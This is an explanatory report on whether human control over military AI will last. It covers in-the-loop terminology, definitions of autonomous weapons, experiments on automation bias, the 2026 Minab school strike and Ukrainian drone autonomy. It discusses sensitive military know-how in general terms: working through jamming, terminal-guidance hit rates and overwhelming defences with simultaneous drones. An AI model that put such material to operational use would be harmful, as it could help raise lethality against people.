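# Will human control over military AI last, or will some state gain by removing it?

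## What does human control over military AI mean, and what is being asked about it?

Military AI is software that armed forces use to find targets, plan operations and steer weapons. Many governments hold that a person should control any decision to kill made with its help, a requirement usually called human control. People decide more slowly than machines, so a force that removes human control may strike sooner than one that keeps it, and its rivals may then remove theirs. Whether human control can last under that pressure depends partly on what the term means, and soldiers, lawyers and campaigners use it for rather different things.

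A person can be involved at several stages of a strike. Suppose a surveillance drone's camera detects a warm shape under trees. Software compares the shape with stored images, labels it a rocket launcher and follows it as it moves off. A person or a machine must then decide whether the shape really is a launcher, whether the law allows an attack, who else is nearby, and whether other targets should come first. Then a loitering munition (a small flying bomb that circles until it attacks) dives, corrects its course over the last few hundred metres and explodes. NATO staffs divide an attack on a fleeting target like this into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that armed forces could in principle hand each stage of choosing a target to a machine.

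With a human in the loop, the munition cannot dive until a person approves that strike. With a human on the loop, it dives by itself, but a person watches and can call it off. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves, watches or can stop the strike once the munition is activated. A diagram in *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, shows the basic mechanism. Sensors produce data, analysis of the data determines the action, and force follows, all inside an "envelope" of time and space without human engagement. "Out of the loop" could mean an envelope of ten minutes over one wood or of a day over a whole province.

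Engineers have sorted machines this way since at least 1965, but the vocabulary fits weapons awkwardly. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) shows this with the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the loop is the whole drive, but on it if the loop is only the management of speed and distance. The US Air Force's planned robot wingmen raise the same problem, because the pilot of a crewed jet will give orders that uncrewed aircraft carry out. Some people would put that pilot in the loop and others on it, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

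DiNapoli's more serious complaint is that being "in the loop" sets no standard for what the person does. Someone who approves a target after a two-second glance is as much in the loop as someone who studies it for a day. The type of weapon doesn't determine whether a person is in the loop, either. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that the same loitering munition may switch between strikes that a human authorises and strikes that software carries out, depending on the mission.

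### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most definitions of autonomous weapons rest on the verbs "select" and "engage". The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, uses nearly the same words. Engaging a target means attacking it, and selecting one means picking it out from other candidates. Selection is harder to define because people do some of it even when the weapon is autonomous.

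The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars, shows how humans and a weapon can divide the work of selecting targets. Its designers and operators decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of their signals, and set how close a match must be. A crew can then launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy circles, compares the emissions it picks up with the library, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari stresses that determining that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the particular object in front of a sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The person who activates such a weapon knows what kind of thing it will attack, but may not know which one, when or where.

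In September 2026 government experts adopted a similar formula by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that their text covers any combination of weapons and components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair recorded that a system with this capability is covered whatever purpose it was designed for. He also said that personnel select the target when they pick out a particular enemy formation, but the system selects it when they name a class of objects and the system determines which of them to attack.

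The US Department of Defense's definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes those whose operators can override them, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports. An autonomous weapon may therefore have a human supervising it ("on the loop") or none at all. The term is used more loosely outside official documents, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* states bluntly that it has no settled meaning.

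People often confuse autonomous weapons with systems whose targets a person chooses. A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard, but a person at a console picks the target and fires. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. The American HARM missile homes in on a radar's emissions much as a Harpy does, but when a pilot fires it at a known radar, the pilot has chosen the target. Sari adds that a change of settings can shift this boundary. If the crew lets a missile's seeker lock on to any member of a class of targets within a search area, terminal guidance starts to become target selection.

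Decision-support systems make recommendations but do not fire weapons. Project Maven, an American programme, picks out objects in drone video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to propose targets. A person makes at least one decision between the software's recommendation and any attack, though Sari warns that in some cases the operator may have little to do but confirm.

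### Weapons that already fire without approval

Armed forces have never required a person's approval for every shot. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends American warships, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. It searches for threats, evaluates them, tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input. Patriot, the American air-defence missile system that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, has an automatic mode in which it fires unless its crew intervenes. Mines, which are far older and cruder, explode when anyone or anything sets them off.

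Whether mines count as autonomous weapons depends on the definition. Sari excludes them because a mine does not choose between possible targets. Most governments in the CCW talks are willing to exclude them too, since a separate CCW protocol already governs mines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report the complaint that the US definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The label matters less to whether human control will last than the precedent that states have long tolerated weapons that kill with nobody watching.

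The defensive guns have drawn little protest because an incoming missile is a military target, few civilians are in the sky around a warship, and a crew may have only seconds to respond. US policy makes such weapons easier to approve. The trade publication Breaking Defense notes that operator-supervised systems protecting uncrewed vehicles are exempt from senior review if they fire only at equipment and not at people. The Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, fits this pattern less well because it is an offensive weapon that searches for targets over land, although those targets are radars rather than people.

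The restraint that may not last therefore applies where civilians live, and covers attacks on people and on objects that are military only in some circumstances. It is narrower than a rule that machines never fire by themselves. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that still classifies the bus as a military target will kill the passengers. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

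### Meaningful human control

Terms such as "in the loop" reveal little about the quality of a person's involvement, so many states and campaigners ask for meaningful human control. They mean that a person understands the weapon, can influence what it does and answers for each use of force. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, makes the user's working understanding of the system a key component in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), and argues that nobody can bear meaningful responsibility without control. The ICRC puts more weight on the machine, which it says must be predictable and reliable enough for the user to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. DiNapoli, who wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard and stop talking about loops, thinks people can establish control at several stages, including while they develop the system.

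Measured this way, a person can be in the loop without having control. The harder case is the reverse, in which a person sets tight limits on targets, area and duration, activates the weapon and then has no further part. The ICRC accepts that this can be lawful for some weapons, provided users satisfy themselves at activation that every strike that could follow will comply with the law. Sari finds this position unstable because there is nothing to verify until the weapon has found a particular object. Some of the checking must therefore happen after activation, when only the machine can do it.

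States have agreed on less than the campaigners want. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the September text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were cut before adoption. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that control need not be constant or direct at every phase of a weapon's use. A government could therefore follow its own reading of human control while doing what others would call removal, which means taking the human out of the loop for some class of decisions, openly or in practice.

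### Four levels of decision

People arguing about human control also often fail to distinguish between decisions of very different scope. The smallest is how to steer a munition during its final approach, the last seconds before it reaches an object that a person has chosen. Software has done this for decades, and few people object. The next level up is target selection, deciding what the weapon attacks, and most of the diplomatic and legal dispute is about this level.

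Running a battle involves broader decisions still, including where to send forces, which targets to strike first and how fast to press the attack. Commanders make these decisions, increasingly with advice from software. Anduril, an American arms company, advertises a battle-management platform that links thousands of sensors and weapons "at machine speed". Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that advisory systems can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out, and so fall outside strict definitions of an autonomous weapon. A headquarters could therefore hand over much of the running of a battle to software while a person still approved every strike.

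Nuclear launch is the highest level. In 2024 the White House forbade US agencies to use AI meant to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This covers both the information a president acts on and the launch itself. Speed, the harm an error can do and the chance to correct it differ so much between these levels that human control may well fail at one level and last at another.

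### The wording of the question

The question is whether human control over military AI will keep its value long enough that no state finds an advantage in removing it. Nearly every term in that question needs explaining.

Human control may have military value, if a person catches mistakes or notices that the situation has changed, so that the force fights better. It may have legal and moral value, if law or conscience requires that a human decide on a killing and answer for it. It may also have stabilising value, if a pause for thought gives two frightened governments time to avoid a war that neither wants. Better machines could eliminate the military value without reducing the moral value. Whether removing human control gives a military advantage and whether it is permissible are therefore separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The stabilising value raises a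 different problem, because both sides benefit from it while the side that keeps human control gives up speed.

Whether human control lasts "long enough" should be judged over decades, because weapons stay in service that long. The Phalanx naval gun has been in service for forty-six years, and a gun that a navy buys today could still be at sea in the 2070s, running software that nobody has written yet. A five-year forecast can rely on the faults of present machines, but a forecast for several decades has to explain what would hold states back if those faults disappeared. The period might be shorter if restraint only has to last until states can replace it with something firmer, such as an agreement whose observance they can check.

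"No state" is the most demanding part of the question, because the outcome depends on the state with the most to gain from removing human control, not on the average government. That state may be one that is losing a war or running out of soldiers. If each of ten military powers independently had a one per cent chance of removing the human in any given year, the chance that all ten would keep human control for thirty years would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about five per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real governments do not act independently, and a shared fear of the consequences could hold all ten back. The question does not cover non-state armed groups, although the ICRC worries about them too.

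Lastly, "finds advantageous" refers to what a state believes. A state that thinks it will fight better without humans will remove them whether or not it is right, and a state that overlooks a real advantage in removing them will leave them in place. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see a bias towards overestimating the advantage, because officials who cannot tell how much AI weapons will matter may overrate them for fear of investing too little. The mistake might become clear only in a war, after rivals had copied it.

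## What does a human add to a decision to use force?

A person who reviews a proposed strike may recognise a situation the software was not designed to handle, judge whether the attack makes sense in context, or stop a fault before other weapons repeat it. That person is also legally responsible for the result. How much of this a person contributes depends on the time and information available.

Older weapons such as Phalanx follow rules that engineers wrote. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples, and its accuracy can fall sharply when a scene differs from them. For example, the American policy group ARI says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly over Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. The model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so the operator gets no warning. An enemy can also create unfamiliar scenes on purpose,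 with camouflage or false signals. Even in an unfamiliar landscape, an analyst who spots a climbing frame beside a supposed rocket launcher will wonder why children would be there. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) counts common sense and judgement of context among human strengths, but warns against treating such strengths as fixed, because working with a machine changes how people decide.

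Context matters most for proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but it has no agreed way to weigh their lives against destroying a radar. The radar's value depends on the commander's plan. It may be worth a great deal tonight, when aircraft must fly past it, and very little tomorrow. Someone who knows the plan can also wait an hour for a nearby market to close. At sea or in an empty desert, a commander can make most of these judgements before activating a weapon, so a human adds most where civilians come and go.

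Stopping a repeated fault takes less skill. A gunner who mistakes a tractor for a tank makes one error, but identical software in a thousand munitions can repeat the error wherever there is a similar tractor. A person can limit the damage by checking the first few results and ordering a halt. That person must be able to see what the weapons hit and still contact the rest, but doesn't need to approve each strike. If all the weapons attack within a minute, nobody has time to stop them.

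A person can add legal responsibility to a decision without outperforming the machine, because a court can try an officer but not a weapon. An officer who knows they could be tried may take more care. But blaming the officer is fair only if they had a real chance to decide otherwise.

### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Patriot relies partly on an electronic system called identification friend or foe to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents in part to failures in that system and in the automated tracking. The crews were there to catch such errors, but established practice favoured the automated settings,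 and the errors led to launches. The crews therefore added little when the force needed them most. Commanders also failed to prevent the second accident, though they had several days after the first to act.

A human veto improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the machine when the two disagree. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An automatic system that acted on that identification and held its fire on airliners would have spared everyone aboard.

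For some tasks, armed forces have already concluded that human control does not improve the outcome. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, cites the US Navy's F/A-18 flight manual, which tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" during a catapult launch while watching it closely. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely. But a catapult launch is far more predictable than a battle, and engineers can test it thousands of times.

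Accident records also overrepresent bad decisions. Investigators study the aircraft that crews shot down, but a crew that rightly holds its fire usually leaves nothing to investigate. The exceptions tend to be cases with enormous stakes, as in 1983, when a Soviet officer judged a warning of American missiles to be false. In experiments, researchers can count the good decisions as well as the bad ones.

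### Experiments on people who take advice from machines

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten more aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds and with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was described as extensively tested and whether the advice was right.

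Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated probability of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages people to rely on AI too much. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. Participants had got barely more than half of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

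In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful observer could see the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and the other group in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the estimates rose to about 8 and 18 per cent. Training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it.

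Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as excessive distrust. That figure looks doubtful. They count 516 cadet trials, roughly the number that all the easier rounds with AI advice would produce, so the total seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice.

A ten-second quiz doesn't reproduce the fear and fatigue of a warship's control room, and cadets are not experienced officers. Still, the evidence that trained people resist bad advice better is encouraging. But Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has little reason to study the next one closely, so making a system more accurate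 could make its operators worse at catching its mistakes.

Even an attentive checker may not improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments and found that, on average, a human and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation in performance (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

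*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes an example from that analysis in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, the human alone 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. The humans overruled the AI when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. In experiments where humans alone were better than the AI, the pairs outperformed both. If the same holds in war, a human veto will improve targeting when the human is more accurate than the system and worsen it when the system is more accurate.

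The experiments in that analysis were mostly on older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the ones from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, so the problem might have been fading. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI for which AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results of 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

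Human–AI pairs did relatively well when each partner handled different parts of a task. A re-analysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found that the AI's explanations were associated with gains when people also learned how their decisions turned out, and with losses when they didn't. Armed forces may struggle to provide that feedback. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that commanders may see a strike's effects through the same data systems that informed the decision, and so infer the outcome rather than observe it.

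Average accuracy also leaves out how harmful the errors are. In the example above, the pair makes 31 errors per hundred decisions and the AI alone makes 27. The pair would still be the better choice if its errors were, on average, more than about 13 per cent less harmful. For example, a reviewer who wrongly blocks a few justified strikes but prevents the bombing of a school could easily be worth having.

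### The 2026 campaign against Iran

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000.

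The staff prepared the first day's list of a thousand targets in advance, so nobody had to review them at a rate of one every 86 seconds. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that they reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within a few days, a task for which they would earlier have had weeks or months. Suppose that "a few days" means four, that everyone worked twelve hours a day, that each target had one review, and that the staff reviewed the month's other 12,000 targets at an even pace over 29 days. The time for each target then depends on how many reviews ran at the same time.

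| Targets | One person who sees every target | Ten teams sharing the list | Fifty teams sharing the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Next 12,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 1 hour 27 minutes |

The actual number of reviewers is not public. Analysts who shared the work may have had time to examine each target properly, but a commander who personally approved every target could have done little more than read a summary. Armed forces may also be tempted to use software to cut staff instead of giving each person more time to review targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war an American corps using the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, needed only twenty people to match a 2003 targeting cell of more than two thousand.

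In the Iran campaign, Maven combined satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites people familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who say Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. According to press reports from March, it also generated and ranked targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, insists that humans made the final decision on what to attack and when. The public record does not show how many targets the software proposed first or how often people rejected its suggestions.

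On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Most of the detail comes from a single Bloomberg investigation, which relied on anonymous officials and was relayed by other outlets. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* recounts that an analyst reportedly noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The outdated entry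 went into Maven, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

People were in the loop throughout. Berliner Zeitung lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders among those who handled the site. The Pentagon had cut its teams of specialists in preventing civilian harm, and those specialists never reviewed the site.

Accounts differ on why nobody caught the error. Officials involved in the inquiry say some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which would be a clear case of automation bias. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, say the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency". Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for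 deadly Iran school strike* had already blamed people in March. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

No published evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself, and the same database entry could have led to the same strike without any AI. The software probably helped set a pace that made a second look less likely, although the White House had also demanded an overwhelming assault. A firmer account may have to wait for the Pentagon's own report, which was still unpublished in mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine old intelligence and flag contradictions. These have reportedly found some anomalies, so software can apparently do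 part of the checking that people failed to do.

Software seems less likely to take over the judgement of whether more strikes serve any purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but do not address whether hitting them faster brings victory. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces.

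### Whether a person has to decide

One argument for human control is based on dignity and does not depend on accuracy. According to this argument, a person about to be killed has a claim to another human being's consideration, because only a human can understand what a death means, hesitate to cause it or show mercy. A machine only matches a person to a profile, so on this view it wrongs the victim even if a soldier in the same position would have fired.

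One argument for human control is that someone can be held accountable after an attack. Homeland Security Newswire describes a weapon that keeps learning in the field and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Responsibility might lie with the commander who authorised the weapon, the operator who activated it, its developer, the engineers who trained its software or the authority that certified it. If none of them intended or foresaw the attack, the victim's family may find nobody to hold accountable, and the next commander has less reason to be careful.

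Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a shell fired over a hill cannot consider its victims either, yet few people think artillery is wrong in itself. Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that a gunner at least chose where to fire, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon over a small area for ten minutes has made much the same choice. Defenders also say that civilians care more about surviving than about who decides. If machines killed fewer civilians by mistake, requiring humans to decide would lead to more civilian deaths for the sake of a principle. This reply is strong if the premise is true, but quizzes about aircraft silhouettes cannot establish it.

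Kahn argues that people remain accountable for what autonomous weapons do. Armed forces already have rules about who answers when a ship runs aground, and she expects them to write similar rules for autonomous weapons. Under such rules, an officer would always be held responsible, but it would be the right officer only if he or she could have predicted what the weapon would do. This is why the ICRC emphasizes predictability so strongly.

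Existing law places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm, but no general rule requires a person to approve each strike. A weapon that strikes without such approval can therefore be lawful, as the ICRC accepts for some weapons, and its use is easiest to justify against warships far from civilian traffic. Human approval does not make a strike lawful either. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated intelligence behind the Minab attack as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports.

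### A human in name only

What an approver adds to each proposed strike can be set out as a simple sum:

value = (p × c × H) − ((1 − p) × r × B) − T

Here p is the chance that the proposal is wrong, c is the chance that the person catches the error, and H is the harm this avoids. The chance that the person blocks a sound strike is r, and B is the military value of that strike. T is the disadvantage of waiting for the person and keeping a link to the weapon. A careful reviewer with good information can be worth having even when errors are rare, because H may be the deaths of a school full of children. If the reviewer approves everything, c and r are both close to zero, and only T remains.

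Armed forces can drift into this position. Annett and Giordano describe how software that begins as an analytical tool comes to filter and rank the options, while the faster tempo leaves the person less time to think about them. Bode warns that the person may become "ornamental". ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. At five seconds each, one person could still approve a thousand targets in 83 minutes.

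A nominal approver does little for the moral case for human control either, because the victim gets no real consideration and the approver takes the blame for a decision that the software and the schedule largely determined. A state that removes this person avoids the delay and loses very little judgement, since most of it was already gone. It would lose far more by removing careful human control, but that control takes time, trained staff and fresh intelligence, which a force in a hurry cuts first.

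## What does a force gain in battle by removing the human?

A force that removes the human no longer depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Its weapons may also react sooner and attack in greater numbers, and fewer of its soldiers have to work within the enemy's reach. Most of the evidence on these four gains comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies use huge numbers of cheap drones. But much of the apparent benefit of removing people there comes from terminal guidance, with a person still choosing the target. A state weighing removal should count only the gains it cannot get while keeping the human.

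The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and is steered by a pilot watching its camera feed. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says a one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400, and cites Ukrainian officials who credit drones with more than 80 per cent of enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. In July 2026, the month President Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov attributed about 95 per cent of Russian front-line casualties to Ukrainian drones, according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*. The first figure counts targets and the second counts casualties, and both come from officials with an interest in defending the drone programme. Even a much lower share would make drones one of Ukraine's main weapons, so anything that makes them hit more often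 matters a great deal.

### Working through jamming

An FPV pilot needs to receive video from the drone and send commands back. A jammer drowns out both signals by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Hills and buildings can also block the signals, and friendly jammers sometimes cut off a force's own drones. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers describe portable Russian jammers that protect a vehicle or gun out to 200 or 300 metres in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The pilot therefore tends to lose the picture in the last few seconds of an attack, when steering matters most.

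With terminal guidance, the pilot finds and confirms the target from outside the jammed zone. Software then flies the last stretch, even if the link fails. CSIS gives the hit rates below. The last column is one divided by the hit rate.

| How the drone makes its final approach | Drones that hit | Average number of drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, by hand | 10–20 per cent | 5–10 |
| Highly skilled pilot, by hand | 30–50 per cent | 2–3.3 |
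| Terminal guidance | 70–80 per cent | 1.3–1.4 |

These numbers fit what CSIS heard from Ukrainian forces, who often needed one or two guided drones for a target that had previously taken eight or nine. But the figures come from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the technology, and the units that received guided drones first may already have been better. Compared with the best pilots, terminal guidance improves the odds by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.7, a useful but much smaller gain.

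A Ukrainian trial in September 2026 offers a partial check. Censor.NET reported in *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* that the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, invited seven companies to attack a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and strike with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts. A company would have about a 6 per cent chance of passing if its true hit rate were 15 per cent, and about an 84 per cent chance if it were 75 per cent. The second figure is close to the share of companies that passed. The trial did not test whether the drones could tell an enemy vehicle from a friendly one.

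The ministry also announced that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, a figure repeated in Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The ministry did not say how many hits there were, and the number at the start of the year may have been low. In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built. The ministry has maintained throughout that a human decides whether to use the AI guidance.

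If 70 to 80 per cent of guided drones already hit, removing that human could raise the number of hits on the same missions by only about 25 to 43 per cent, even if the autonomous drone never missed. The gain would be smaller in practice, because some of the remaining misses have nothing to do with the link. Terminal guidance, by comparison, multiplied an ordinary pilot's hits by at least three and a half.

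That ceiling does not apply to missions that nobody can fly today. Russia also has larger jammers that disrupt links across wide areas, and a pilot who loses contact before finding a target has no target to confirm. An autonomous drone could keep searching. It could also attack far behind the front, where a video link may not reach. Both armies have a partial alternative, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

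Russia is working on autonomy for longer-range weapons. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, describes Russian drones and missiles that keep homing on a target after they lose their operator. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of newer weapons that search for and choose their own targets. The evidence for the older capability is stronger because Ukraine has been attacked with it for some time, while the claim about the newer weapons rests on Ukraine's intelligence about its enemy. If that claim is right, deep strikes are where removing the human adds most to what terminal guidance already does.

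### Reacting sooner

CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds between a drone's camera and its pilot's response on some links. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at the truck on the screen will miss it. Software on board tracks the truck without the delay and can correct the drone's course continuously. This large gain in speed comes entirely from terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone during its final approach to the target.

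Removing the human would save the time a person takes to choose the target, but that may not make the strike any faster. Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour spots a truck one kilometre away. The drone needs 36 seconds to get there, so a pilot who looks at the picture for ten seconds while it flies doesn't delay the strike. Approval slows the attack only when the person takes longer to decide than the weapon takes to arrive, when the target is about to disappear, or when there are too many targets to look at.

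Much of the acceleration in Ukraine has come before a person decides whether to strike. The Cipher Brief reports that AI target identification, combined with large numbers of cheap drones, has cut the time from detecting a target to striking it from days to minutes. Ukraine's Avengers software, which scans video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people still validate. At that rate, a new one appears about every 50 seconds, and ten people on duty at all hours would have about eight minutes for each. Exhausted analysts might well start to approve whatever appears, as the article warns, but a force could add analysts long before it had to give up human review.

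Air defence is different because a defender may have only seconds for each drone when dozens attack together. With many Ukrainian interceptors, an operator still locks on to the incoming drone and the interceptor then flies itself, which helps in bad weather and under jamming, as RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) explains. The designers of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor intended it to find and destroy drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. This is probably the clearest case in the war for doing without approval, but it resembles the shipboard guns that states have accepted since 1980, in that the target is a machine and people supervise.

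The same reasoning could apply to ground combat if machines become the main targets there too. NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* reports that Fedorov expects remote piloting to come first, then autonomous systems that attack targets, and eventually battles between autonomous drones. A two-second delay could decide a fight between two drones, but it would rarely matter against an artillery piece under a camouflage net.

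### Attacking in greater numbers

A pilot who steers by hand can fly only one drone at a time, and Ukraine is building far more drones than it has pilots. NV reports that Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's drone programme, expects Ukraine to make six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, or roughly 16,000 to 19,000 a day. The Pentagon's programme will have ordered just under 200,000 by February 2027.

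A shortage of pilots limits how many of these drones can attack together more than how many can be flown in total. If each flight took half an hour of a pilot's time, 1,200 pilots could fly 19,000 drones in one eight-hour shift. But suppose a position's defenders can stop ten drones a minute. If twenty drones arrive spread over ten minutes, the defenders will stop them all, but if all twenty arrive in the same minute, ten will get through. A unit with five pilots cannot fly twenty drones at once by hand, however many it owns.

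Terminal guidance eases this restriction. A pilot can turn to the next drone once the last one has locked on. Because each target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, the same pilots can hit at least four times as many targets. New pilots are also easier to find, since CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

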